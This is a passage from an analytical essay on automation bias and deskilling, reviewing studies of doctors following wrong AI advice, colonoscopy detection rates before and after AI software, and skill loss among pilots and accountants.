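She also learns from experience to distrust her own doubts. Suppose that when she checks, she doubts 80% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones. If she checked 1,000 recommendations from this system, she would doubt eight of the ten wrong ones and about 50 of the 990 right ones, so only 14% of her doubts would be justified. If the system were right only 80% of the time, 80% of her doubts would be justified. Each unjustified doubt leads to a phone call or an unnecessary test, and after enough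 of these she may stop acting on her doubts.

| Accuracy of the AI | Errors per 1,000 recommendations | Chance that 50 checks turn up no error | Share of her doubts that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | almost zero | 80% |
| 95% | 50 | 8% | 46% |
| 99% | 10 | 61% | 14% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 95% | 2% |

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained complacency in terms of attention in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments. They found that it appears when people have several things to do at once and the tasks they do by hand compete for attention with the automated one. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it.

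Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the best-known demonstration in 1993. Volunteers in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges for faults. They had to step in whenever the system missed one. They caught only about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four fifths when it kept switching between high and low. When the gauges were their only task, they caught nearly all the missed faults. So the volunteers could spot the faults, but they mostly looked elsewhere when they had other work to do and the system behaved predictably.

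Parasuraman and Manzey argued that attention also plays a part in automation bias, because a person can look straight at the evidence against a recommendation without taking it in. According to their review, training and instructions do not prevent it, and it affects teams as well as individuals. Most of that research predates AI advisers that write fluent paragraphs and cite sources, so researchers have had to retest how doctors respond when such an adviser is wrong.

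### What doctors do with wrong advice

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues ran the most cited of these tests in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), one of the main studies that *Augmentation or erosion?* assesses. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and use a standard scale to grade how suspicious each one looked. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system, though the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

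When the suggestion was right, inexperienced readers gave the correct grade about 80% of the time and very experienced readers 82%, so a hospital could hardly have told the two groups apart. When it was wrong, the inexperienced readers were right only 20% of the time and the very experienced ones 46%. The suggestions were right for 70% of the last 40 images, so a reader who copied every one would have scored 70%. At the rates above, the inexperienced readers would have scored about 62%, and even the very experienced ones, at about 71%, would have done barely better than by copying.

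The experiment exaggerates how many mistakes such advice would cause in practice, because no hospital would knowingly keep software that was wrong on 30% of mammograms. It may understate how far attention lapses, since readers who saw a wrong suggestion every few images had more reason to stay alert than a radiologist whose software errs once a week. The radiologists also never read the images without suggestions, so the drop from 80% to 20% combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice, and some of the 12 images may simply have been difficult.

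In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, run in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

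Doctors given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since only three cases contained errors, the flawed advice must have lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points if it did no harm on the others. Twenty hours of training and about 12 minutes per case were not enough to stop the errors from lowering scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

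This comparison, too, is between good advice and bad, with no unaided group. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) shows why such a group matters. In the study, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. An AI assistant followed every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only about half of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time, compared with 39% for doctors who could not. A hospital that counted only how often its doctors agreed with the AI's errors would blame the AI for many mistakes that they would have made anyway. The 17-point gap could be due to chance in a study of this size.

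Researchers can tell whether advice changed a doctor's mind only if they know what she answered before seeing it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) collected these first answers from 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After answering each question, the doctors saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

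The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 did worse with CORA than without it. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. This clear net benefit depended heavily on the citations. When CORA was right and the doctor was wrong, doctors adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the doctor was right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

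These doctors were still checking. The researchers had asked them to examine every source, and doing so seems to have persuaded some of them to give up a right answer. Relying on citations was sensible, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 66% of the others. But a passage can fit an answer without showing that the answer is the best one for the patient. For example, a guideline may correctly state that blood-pressure tablets cause dizziness, but that doesn't help a woman whose dizziness comes from a bleeding stomach.

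The effect of the citations is less certain than these percentages suggest. The researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations, and a doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The most worrying figure also comes from only 23 decisions.

### Low harm without much resistance

Some recent trials seem more reassuring. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, tested a specialised system for reading slides of lung tissue. Eight pathologists diagnosed the same 658 cases with and without its predictions, at least four weeks apart, giving 5,264 pairs of readings. Their accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% with the AI, and they worked faster. Pathologists who had been right without the AI adopted a wrong prediction from it in only 12 readings.

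That number is so low mainly because the AI was right in 97.7% of readings. In 93 of the 120 readings it got wrong (77.5%), the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's mistake. In 81 of those 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so the AI did not cause most of these errors. The fair test of whether pathologists resist wrong advice is the 34 readings in which the pathologist had been right alone and the AI was wrong. They switched to the wrong diagnosis in 12 of them, about as often as the dermatology doctors gave up a right answer.

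| | Chanda and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made with the AI | 736 | 5,264 |
| Person right alone, AI wrong | 48 | 34 |
| Person then gave up the right answer | 17 (35%) | 12 (35%) |
| Right answers lost this way per 1,000 decisions | 23 | 2 |

The match is partly luck, because the numbers are so small and the designs differ. Still, the pathologists lost a tenth as many right answers per 1,000 decisions, even though they were no better at resisting bad advice. If their hospital switched to a less accurate system and they behaved the same way, the harm would grow with the number of errors.

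The 120 wrong predictions came from only 15 cases, which all eight pathologists read. Without the AI, they were right in 83% of all readings but only 28% of readings of those 15 cases. The AI tended to fail on slides that also misled people, so the pathologists were least able to correct it when it was wrong. A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary cases therefore overstates how many of an AI's errors she will catch.

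Guo and colleagues found the opposite problem much more often. In 324 readings, the pathologist had been wrong alone and the diagnosis stayed wrong even though the AI was right. Pathologists using the AI were about six points less accurate than the AI alone. On this measure they deferred too little, and a general instruction to be more sceptical could have made them less accurate. The result may not apply to other hospitals, because all eight pathologists worked at one hospital, which had also supplied slides for developing the system.

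A study of cardiologists showed good checking more directly. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, gave general cardiologists at Stanford the records of 107 real patients, most of whom had suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one of them with help from AMIE, an experimental Google system. Other specialists, who did not know which assessment was which, found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it, and important omissions in 17.8% and 37.4% respectively.

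The cardiologists reported that AMIE had invented something clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. In one, it described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the scan report, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. In another, two measurements of how well the heart was pumping disagreed, and AMIE, which did not have the dates, concluded that one must be a mistake. A cardiologist went back to the chart and found that the patient had received treatment between the two tests, which explained the change.

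O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists usually identify such inventions. Their data can't establish this, because the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports and leaves out anything they missed. The errors that remained in 13.1% of the assisted assessments could have started with AMIE or with the cardiologists. The trial is good evidence that cardiologists did better with AMIE than alone, but the researchers warn about automation bias. A hospital would need to plant errors or review AMIE's output separately to learn what share of its errors cardiologists catch.

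A trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist is even harder to interpret. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to use the chatbot or not. It talked to each patient for about three and a half minutes, then wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Consultations with these patients took 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4. The researchers tried to tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used the chatbot, and did little better than guessing. They took this as compelling evidence that the specialists were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote.

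But the specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report. Their notes may have stayed the same because they reasoned independently, or because they barely read the reports. Copying would also have been hard to detect in many cases, because the notes and reports agreed on the diagnosis two thirds of the time and seldom contradicted each other, and most of the remaining notes were blank. The specialists didn't ignore the chatbot entirely, since 72 of the 111 called it useful for their decisions and 63 of those valued its diagnostic suggestions. If it misled specialists about one patient in fifty, those patients could be harmed without a visible change in the notes as a whole.

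### What makes a wrong answer easier to catch

Much of the contrast between the alarming and reassuring studies comes from differences in the AI's error rate. Dratsch's readers saw wrong advice on 30% of the test images, half of the Pakistani doctors saw it in half their cases, and the pathologists saw it in 2.3% of readings. A low error rate limits the total harm, but someone who sees few errors gets little practice at recognising them. None of these experiments tested the attentional account's prediction that resistance to wrong advice weakens over months of good advice, which is what hospitals most need to know about.

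Expertise in the task seems to help. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), with and without an AI that sometimes marked healthy vessels as suspicious. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans the AI wrongly marked as unremarkable when they read them without the AI, but only 23% when they read them with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, but the direction is the same as in Dratsch's experiment. This is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that experts become complacent too, because experience can help a radiologist recognise a false alarm when she checks it without making her more likely to check.

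The Pakistani trial suggests that knowing how language models work is a poor substitute for knowing the subject. A doctor who knows that chatbots make things up may still not know whether a chatbot has diagnosed a particular patient correctly.

The cardiologists had the raw scans and test results, so they could check a claim about the heart against them. The doctors who used CORA had sources that it had chosen, which could show that its answer was plausible without showing what it had overlooked. Evidence from outside the adviser is therefore a better check than evidence the adviser supplies, but it doesn't help much if nothing prompts the person to look at it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that accuracy also fell sharply when an AI missed a cancer, an error that leaves nothing marked on the screen for a reader to question.

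Workload is the factor best supported by the older research, but we learn least about it from the new medical experiments, because most of them gave doctors one case at a time and a reason to concentrate. In the Chinese trial, which took place in working clinics, participating specialists saw 28.5 patients per shift, while comparable colleagues saw 24.8. Some of the time the chatbot saved apparently went into seeing more patients. This helps where queues are long, but it also means that an adviser can save time without giving anyone more time to check its advice.

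### When deferring is reasonable

Alberdi (2009) warns against explaining every such failure as complacency. Apparent carelessness may come from the complexity of deciding under uncertainty, where a person's use of the computer varies with the case, their skill and how the computer presents its advice. Someone who follows wrong advice may have weighed the evidence sensibly and been unlucky. To tell complacency from a reasonable risk, we need to ask how much time and effort a check would have taken and what it was likely to achieve.

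Suppose that a recommendation is wrong with probability *p*, that a check would catch and correct the error with probability *d*, that an uncorrected error does harm *H*, and that the check costs *C*. Ignoring the chance that the check itself introduces a mistake, it is worth making if

*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*

If 1% of recommendations are wrong and a check catches half of the errors, a doctor has to check 200 recommendations, on average, to correct one error. At three minutes each, that takes ten hours. Ten hours is a reasonable time to spend finding an untreated stomach bleed, but too long to spend finding an unnecessary reminder to drink more water. So a doctor who never checks these reminders isn't complacent about them, even though some are wrong.

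By the same calculation, if 5% of recommendations are wrong for patients who take several medicines, the doctor has to check 40 of them, which takes two hours, to make one correction. If she could concentrate on these patients, she wastes most of her effort by checking one recommendation in ten at random. She may also go wrong if she checks only what looks odd to her, since the recommendation to lower the dizzy woman's dose looks ordinary.

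*p* also changes when she learns something that counts against the advice. Suppose the AI is right 99% of the time when it blames a tablet for dizziness, so the odds that it is wrong are 1 to 99. The doctor then sees a blood test, unavailable to the AI, that shows anaemia. If that result is 50 times as common when the tablet is not to blame as when it is, the odds become 50 to 99, or about one chance in three that the AI is wrong.

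She could still reasonably think that the tablet is the more likely cause. She should not reject the advice outright, because on these figures she would be wrong twice as often as right. But a one-in-three chance of missing another cause, possibly a bleed, easily justifies another test. If she lowers the dose and does nothing more because the system is right 99% of the time, she is showing automation bias, even if the tablet turns out to have been the cause. The 99% figure is for patients in general, and she already knows that this patient is different.

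Whether she was complacent before she saw the blood test depended on things she could have found out. If the hospital regularly measures the system's errors and will tell her when they increase, she can defer on routine cases without being complacent. If her confidence rests only on months without complaints, she doesn't know *p*. An AI that is right 95% of the time makes five times as many errors as one that is right 99% of the time, but if she checked ten of its answers a week, she would still have an 8% chance of seeing no errors in five weeks. An update that lowered the system's accuracy from 99% to 95% could go unnoticed even longer if she had stopped checking because the system used to be so good.

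## Whether skilled professionals lose skill when they rely on AI

A doctor who has stopped checking an AI adviser can start again if she can still do the work without it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. Most of the medical evidence on whether these fears are justified comes from colonoscopy, because researchers can use the adenoma detection rate to measure doctors' performance over time.

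### Three reasons for doing worse without the AI

Suppose a colonoscopist finds at least one adenoma in 30 of every 100 patients. Her clinic then buys software that draws a box around possible growths. Three months later, on days when the software is off, she finds adenomas in only 24 of every 100 patients.

Her skill may have decayed, so that she no longer notices flat, pale growths she used to recognise at a glance. If so, she would miss them however hard she tried, the loss would be worse after two years than after two months, and she would need practice to reverse it.

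She may still be able to recognise them but look less carefully, because she now expects the software to draw a box around anything suspicious. This drop in effort could begin within days, and it could end quickly if she learned that the software was gone for good or that a colleague would review her recordings.

Or she may not have changed. The clinic may be sending her younger patients, who have fewer adenomas, or giving her 20 minutes for each patient instead of 30. In that case, a colleague who had never used the software would also find fewer adenomas.

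If a doctor finds fewer growths after AI software arrives, the clinic's response should depend on the reason. A doctor whose skill has decayed needs practice, one who has stopped trying needs a reason to try, and one whose mix of patients has changed needs neither. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart just by comparing detection rates from before and after the software arrived. They need a group of doctors who worked through the same months without AI, or a fixed set of recorded colonoscopies that every doctor reads both before and after. They also need a measure of effort, such as how long each doctor spends looking.

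### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) made deskilling an actively debated issue in medicine. Four Polish centres introduced detection software between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a trial. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers later compared colonoscopies from about three months before and three months after its introduction. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the software available, to give the doctors time to get used to it. All 19 doctors were experts who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

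Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjustment for age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of detecting an adenoma were still 31% lower.

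Lack of practice can't explain much of this. The doctors did 648 unaided colonoscopies in the later period, not many fewer than the 795 in the earlier one. They also did 734 with the software, or about 39 each, excluding those the researchers left out. A doctor with 28 years' experience is unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like after 39 assisted procedures, while doing almost as many without assistance. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), makes a similar point and suggests that the doctors may only have changed their habits.

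Budzyń and colleagues also favour this kind of explanation. They suppose that doctors who rely on such software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was marking growths. But that experiment measured behaviour while the software was running, and nobody tracked the Polish doctors' eyes when it was off. The Polish study also has no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they search the bowel. Shorter withdrawals would be the simplest sign of reduced effort.

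In a letter to the journal with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more benign interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor who trusts the software to spot growths may spend less time scanning each frame and more time exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. This is possible, but the Polish study did not measure how the doctors divided their attention. If they had used it better, one would expect some measure to improve, but none of the published measures did.

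The third explanation is hard to dismiss because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, within six weeks of the software's arrival at every centre. That freed the centres to take more patients with symptoms or other medical reasons from their waiting lists, and the number of patients in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Osmani suggests that the doctors may have been rushed or tired. They may not have been much busier, since at least some of the new patients replaced people who would have come for screening. The four centres also contributed oddly similar numbers of patients to the earlier group (197, 198, 199 and 201), so the totals may be a poor guide to workload. A change in the patients seems the more serious possibility. People who have waited a long time may differ from those seen promptly, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than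 a third of patients in both periods, which limits how well any adjustment can account for such differences.

The fall was also very uneven. Among the five women doctors the rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, and among the 14 men from 25.2% to 22.4%. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the women would have found adenomas in about 26 more patients and the men in about 13 more, so five of the 19 doctors account for roughly two thirds of the missing detections. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more, and it is more likely that results from so few doctors depend heavily on a handful of them. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those earlier rates had been high by chance, though this doesn't explain why rates fell at all four centres.

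The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of a fifth, which is about the same proportion as the drop in the detection rate. The fall was not statistically significant because this measure varies more from patient to patient. This weakens a common criticism of the study, made in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), that a real loss of skill is difficult to reconcile with the lack of significant falls in the other measures. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but the doctors found so few of these that the data are compatible with a fall of nearly half. A doctor who looks less carefully would also probably miss small growths before large ones.

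### Why detection was low even with the AI on

On days with the software, the doctors found an adenoma in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%), more than the 22.4% on days without it but less than the 28.4% before they had it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which such software raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%, a relative increase of about a fifth. The same relative increase from 28.4% would have brought the Polish doctors to about 34%.

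The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. If the software improved detection by the usual fifth, doctors working without it should have found adenomas in about 21% of these patients. The 22.4% they achieved unaided would then not show a decline in skill.

The doctors may instead have been searching less carefully every day, with the software making up for only part of the loss. The headline result would then understate the problem, because the clinics would be finding fewer adenomas with AI than they used to find without it.

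The software may also do little in ordinary practice. In a three-month trial at Zhou's hospital, Stanford, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with a different system and 41.8% without one. A weak effect would explain why the software failed to raise the Polish rate, but not why the rate had dropped in the first place. Chance could have contributed, because the adjusted odds ratio for finding an adenoma with the software, compared with the period before it, was 0.80, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.02 that just includes no change.

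Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude from the same figures that doctors in the comparison groups of earlier trials may have been using AI on their other patients and searching less carefully when working without it. This would make AI look more useful than it is. As Zhou says, one would have to check each trial to find out whether those doctors had used AI before.

We can't tell from the data which of these happened. The patients did change at the right time to explain the drop, and that could have lowered both the aided and the unaided rate without any change in the doctors, so it would be a mistake to attribute all six points to lost skill. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, the Polish researchers call their work hypothesis-generating.

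### What happened in Norway when the AI was removed

In June 2026, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues published a prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Yuichi Mori also co-authored the Polish study, so the two studies do not come from opposing groups of researchers.

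The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before they had AI, 26.7% while they had it and 27.2% after it was withdrawn. Their odds of finding one after withdrawal were 0.93 times the odds before AI (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The seven less experienced doctors improved while they had the software, but after it was withdrawn their adjusted odds were about the same as before they had it (1.03 times, interval 0.79 to 1.34).

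Although the experienced doctors showed "no significant change", a five-point fall, nearly as large as the Polish one, is still just possible. Their rate started at 28.3%, and the interval covers true rates from about 23% to 31% after the AI was removed. The equivalent Polish odds ratio, before adjustment, was 0.70, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.90. Both intervals include odds ratios between 0.76 and 0.90, which correspond to falls of about two to five points. If the true effect were the same in both countries, two studies of this size would still differ by this much about 7% of the time. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel cancer detection, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, but the numbers alone conflict only mildly.

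The studies also measured unaided work under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear once the AI has gone. That would fit reduced effort better than decayed skill, because a doctor who knows that no box will appear has every reason to search properly again. The experienced Norwegians had done about 180 colonoscopies each with AI, far more than the Polish doctors, and a real loss of ability should have lasted for at least a while after they stopped using it. However, the final figure averages about 170 procedures per doctor, so a loss that lasted for the first twenty would barely affect it.

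The choice of measure may also matter. The Polish study counted laboratory-confirmed adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian study counted polyps that the doctor judged to be at least 5 mm across. If careless searching mainly makes doctors miss the smallest growths, the Norwegian measure would not detect the change. Doctors could also round a 4 mm polyp up to 5 mm, which would add it to the Norwegian count.

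The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, which is perhaps the biggest obstacle to a reassuring conclusion. Some found its sound signal especially disturbing. People who never came to depend on a tool should not be expected to perform worse when it is removed, so the trial provides little evidence about experts who do depend on one.

Individual doctors' rates changed considerably in this study, although the average hardly moved. Three of the six doctors had lower rates after AI was removed than before it was introduced, and the other three had higher rates. One experienced doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%. Individual changes this large are another reason for caution about the Polish result, which depends largely on five people.

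### Three years in Japan

The Japanese study resembles the Polish one more closely, because its doctors also kept using AI while researchers measured their work without it. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a single centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of its examination rooms had detection software. They matched 2,356 patients from those rooms with 2,356 similar ones from the others. For each group of doctors, they kept a running total of how far detection was above or below what they expected. This method reveals gradual changes that comparing two periods would not show.

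Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived later improved in the rooms without it. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change there. If AI use steadily eroded the ability to find adenomas, some decline should have appeared within three years.

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 were experienced | 53, no novices |
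| Unaided work measured | While still using AI on other days | Before AI and after its removal | While still using AI in other rooms |
| Length of study | About 6 months | 3½ years, with each doctor passing through three phases | 3 years |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one adenoma |
| Unaided result | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% before and 27.2% after (experienced doctors) | Rose among high detectors, no significant change among low detectors |

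Doctors can improve over three years for many other reasons, though, and the centre had no comparison group that never used AI. The doctors there might have improved even more without it. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, is enthusiastic but notes that some of the researchers had developed the software.

The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that doctors in the rooms without AI found significantly more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. It suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If this is right, a doctor's detection rate could hold steady while she gets worse at finding the growths that matter most.

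But an invasive cancer is usually much harder to miss than a 3 mm polyp, and it would be very surprising if experienced doctors using AI missed half of their patients' cancers. The study did not randomise patients, so it seems likelier that more of those with suspected cancer ended up in the rooms without AI, despite the matching. That would also cast some doubt on the reassuring result, because a high detection rate is easier to achieve with sicker patients.

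The review *Augmentation or erosion?* rated the Polish finding as only a signal, and the other two studies further weaken the case for a lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy. A temporary drop in effort remains plausible. Researchers could test for it by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then swapping the groups, as Budzyń and colleagues recommend.

### Pilots

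Colonoscopy software has been in routine use for only a few years, while airline pilots have relied on automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, removing automation in stages. The pilots started with full automation, then steered by hand following the computer's guidance, and then had to work out their course from the instruments. With all automation off, they also had to keep track in their heads of where the aircraft was and where it should go next.

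The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even when they seldom practised, but they had much more trouble with the mental tasks of flying. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) lists keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display among the weakened skills. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work", and that this was where the worrying problems appeared. Researchers had found a similar pattern in the 1970s among pilots returning from a break, who retained well-learned movements but within months lost some of their ability to recall procedures and make calculations.

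This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected fine manual control to fade too. But in the same reply to their critics, the Polish colonoscopy researchers cite a later study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as showing that excessive automation had reduced pilots' manual skills.

Using a simulator removes some of the doubts about the Polish study. Casner and colleagues chose the flights, so changes in the weather or schedule can't explain the pilots' difficulties. Pilots are also unlikely to slack when they know an examiner is watching. Weak skills are the best remaining explanation, but the researchers tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so they couldn't tell whether a pilot who got lost without a map had once navigated well or had never learned to do it properly.

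Casner and colleagues also suggest that pilots' thinking skills may depend on how actively they follow the flight while the automation is on. If so, a pilot who predicts the next turn and then checks whether the computer makes it is practising the skill she would need if the computer failed. The same could be true of a doctor who forms her own opinion before reading the AI's. Complacency would then let errors through now and also leave professionals less able to recognise them later.

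Searching a screen for growths is probably more like scanning instruments than navigating without a map. So even if colonoscopists keep their skill, doctors who let a chatbot piece together a patient's history, medicines and blood tests may lose theirs. None of the colonoscopy studies tested that kind of reasoning.

### Accountants who lost their software

The clearest account of professionals losing skills through automation is *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), which describes accountants whose employer withdrew a program that had automated part of their work. They had used the program, which did not involve AI, continuously for more than a decade. Without it, they found that they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks, which disrupted both their own work and the company's.

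Reduced effort is a poor explanation here, because people who can't remember the steps of a procedure won't recover them by concentrating harder. The tasks were also a normal part of the job, so unusual cases don't explain the result either. This looks like real decay in the kind of knowledge that Casner's pilots also lacked. But Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied only one company, and did not have the accountants' test scores from before the software arrived. Some staff had presumably joined during the ten years and never done the tasks by hand, so they had no skill to lose.

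The researchers call the deskilling latent because the accounts came out right while the program worked, so nobody had cause to suspect a problem. A later case study, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), describes how people who rely on automation pay less attention to what it does, to whether its output is right and to maintaining their own competence. Workers and managers may both fail to acknowledge what is happening. This is a reason to doubt professionals who say they are as capable as ever but have not worked unaided for years.

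The loss was not permanent, as the company's employees found ways to cope and got the work done again. But accountants can usually take a few days to reconstruct a procedure, while a pilot or surgeon may have only a few minutes.

### When losing a skill does no harm

Many skills can be lost without much harm. Few people miss being able to calculate a square root by hand, and Margondai and colleagues cite two large reviews of classroom research in which students who used calculators got better at mathematics. Chehade makes the same argument for medicine with a story about keyhole surgeons who no longer need to know how to open an abdomen.

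Tanner reports this as one surgeon's recollection and gives no figures. Surgeons still switch from keyhole to open surgery in some operations, for example when they can't otherwise control bleeding. Chehade also says that the need took 15 or 20 years to fade, and a skill that is safe to lose in the long run can be dangerous to lose before then. A patient who suffered a complication early in that period, under a surgeon who had never learned the old method, would not have been helped by techniques that came later.

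The US Naval Academy stopped requiring celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the stars, in the late 1990s, after satellite navigation had made it seem obsolete. The Academy brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam or attack GPS. A sextant is far less accurate than GPS, but it makes a good backup because it still works when satellite signals fail. A second GPS receiver and a paper chart may be enough backup for a weekend sailor, but a navy has to expect an opponent to try to disable GPS when it is most needed.

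One way the argument can fail is if the tool disappears. The accountants' employer withdrew theirs deliberately. A hospital can lose an AI adviser through a cyberattack, a price rise or the failure of the company that sells it, and a doctor can lose it by moving to a hospital that uses a different one. How much this matters depends on how long the tool is gone, what happens to people in the meantime, and whether another tool could replace it. A clinic that can postpone its colonoscopies for a week may have little need for doctors who perform very well without AI.

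The argument can also fail when the tool is always available, if somebody is relying on a person to catch its mistakes. Suppose detection software marks 900 of every 1,000 growths, and a doctor searching on her own would find 800. If their misses are unrelated, 20 growths escape both. If her own rate drops to 600, 40 escape both. The clinic's overall detection rate falls only from 98% to 96%, which nobody is likely to notice, but twice as many growths are left in patients. If she looks only where the software puts a box, 100 growths escape. The real numbers would be worse, because software and doctors tend to miss the same difficult growths, just as the pathologists' AI tended to fail on slides that also misled the pathologists.

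An AI adviser that is wrong once in every 20 or 100 cases needs an overseer with much of the skill that the adviser appears to make redundant. Calculators are therefore a misleading precedent. They are so reliable that nobody needs to be able to check them by long division, and a rough estimate will catch most typing errors.

Sessile serrated lesions are a particular concern. These growths are flat, hard to see and can turn into cancer. Levartovsky and Kopylov, writing in the same correspondence as van de Sande and colleagues, worry that detection software helps less with these lesions than with ordinary adenomas. The Polish study left them out of its detection rate, and the Polish researchers agree that any deskilling could be greater for them, since finding them takes more mental effort. If both concerns are right, doctors would lose more skill at finding the growths that software is less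 able to detect for them, but nobody has yet tested this.

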